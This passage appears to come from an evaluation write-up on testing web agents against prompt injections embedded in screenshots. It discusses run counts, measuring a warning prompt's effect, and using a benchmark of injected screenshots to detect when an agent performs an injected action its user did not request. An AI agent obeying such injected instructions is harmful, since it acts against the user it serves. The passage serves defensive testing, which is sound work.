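Measuring the interaction takes many more runs when the injection rarely works. If an injection worked 4% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 1% with the warning, getting a second difference three times its standard error would take about 480 runs in each injected cell. An evaluator can use fewer runs by finding an injection that works fairly often in a pilot test, keeping its wording constant, and reporting that the share applies to that injection. Running every combination twice, for 600 calls, would also show whether the interaction differs between screenshots.

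With only two prompts, the experiment measures the effect of one warning. A claim about users' requests in general needs more prompts. Lee and Choi's benchmark is a good starting point because it has up to five harmless instructions for each web page and 6,168 injected screenshots with matching harmless versions. A tester could run every instruction for a page with every injected version of that page, using an agent in place of the guardrail. None of the instructions could request the injected action, because then some apparent overrides would be the agent doing what its user asked.
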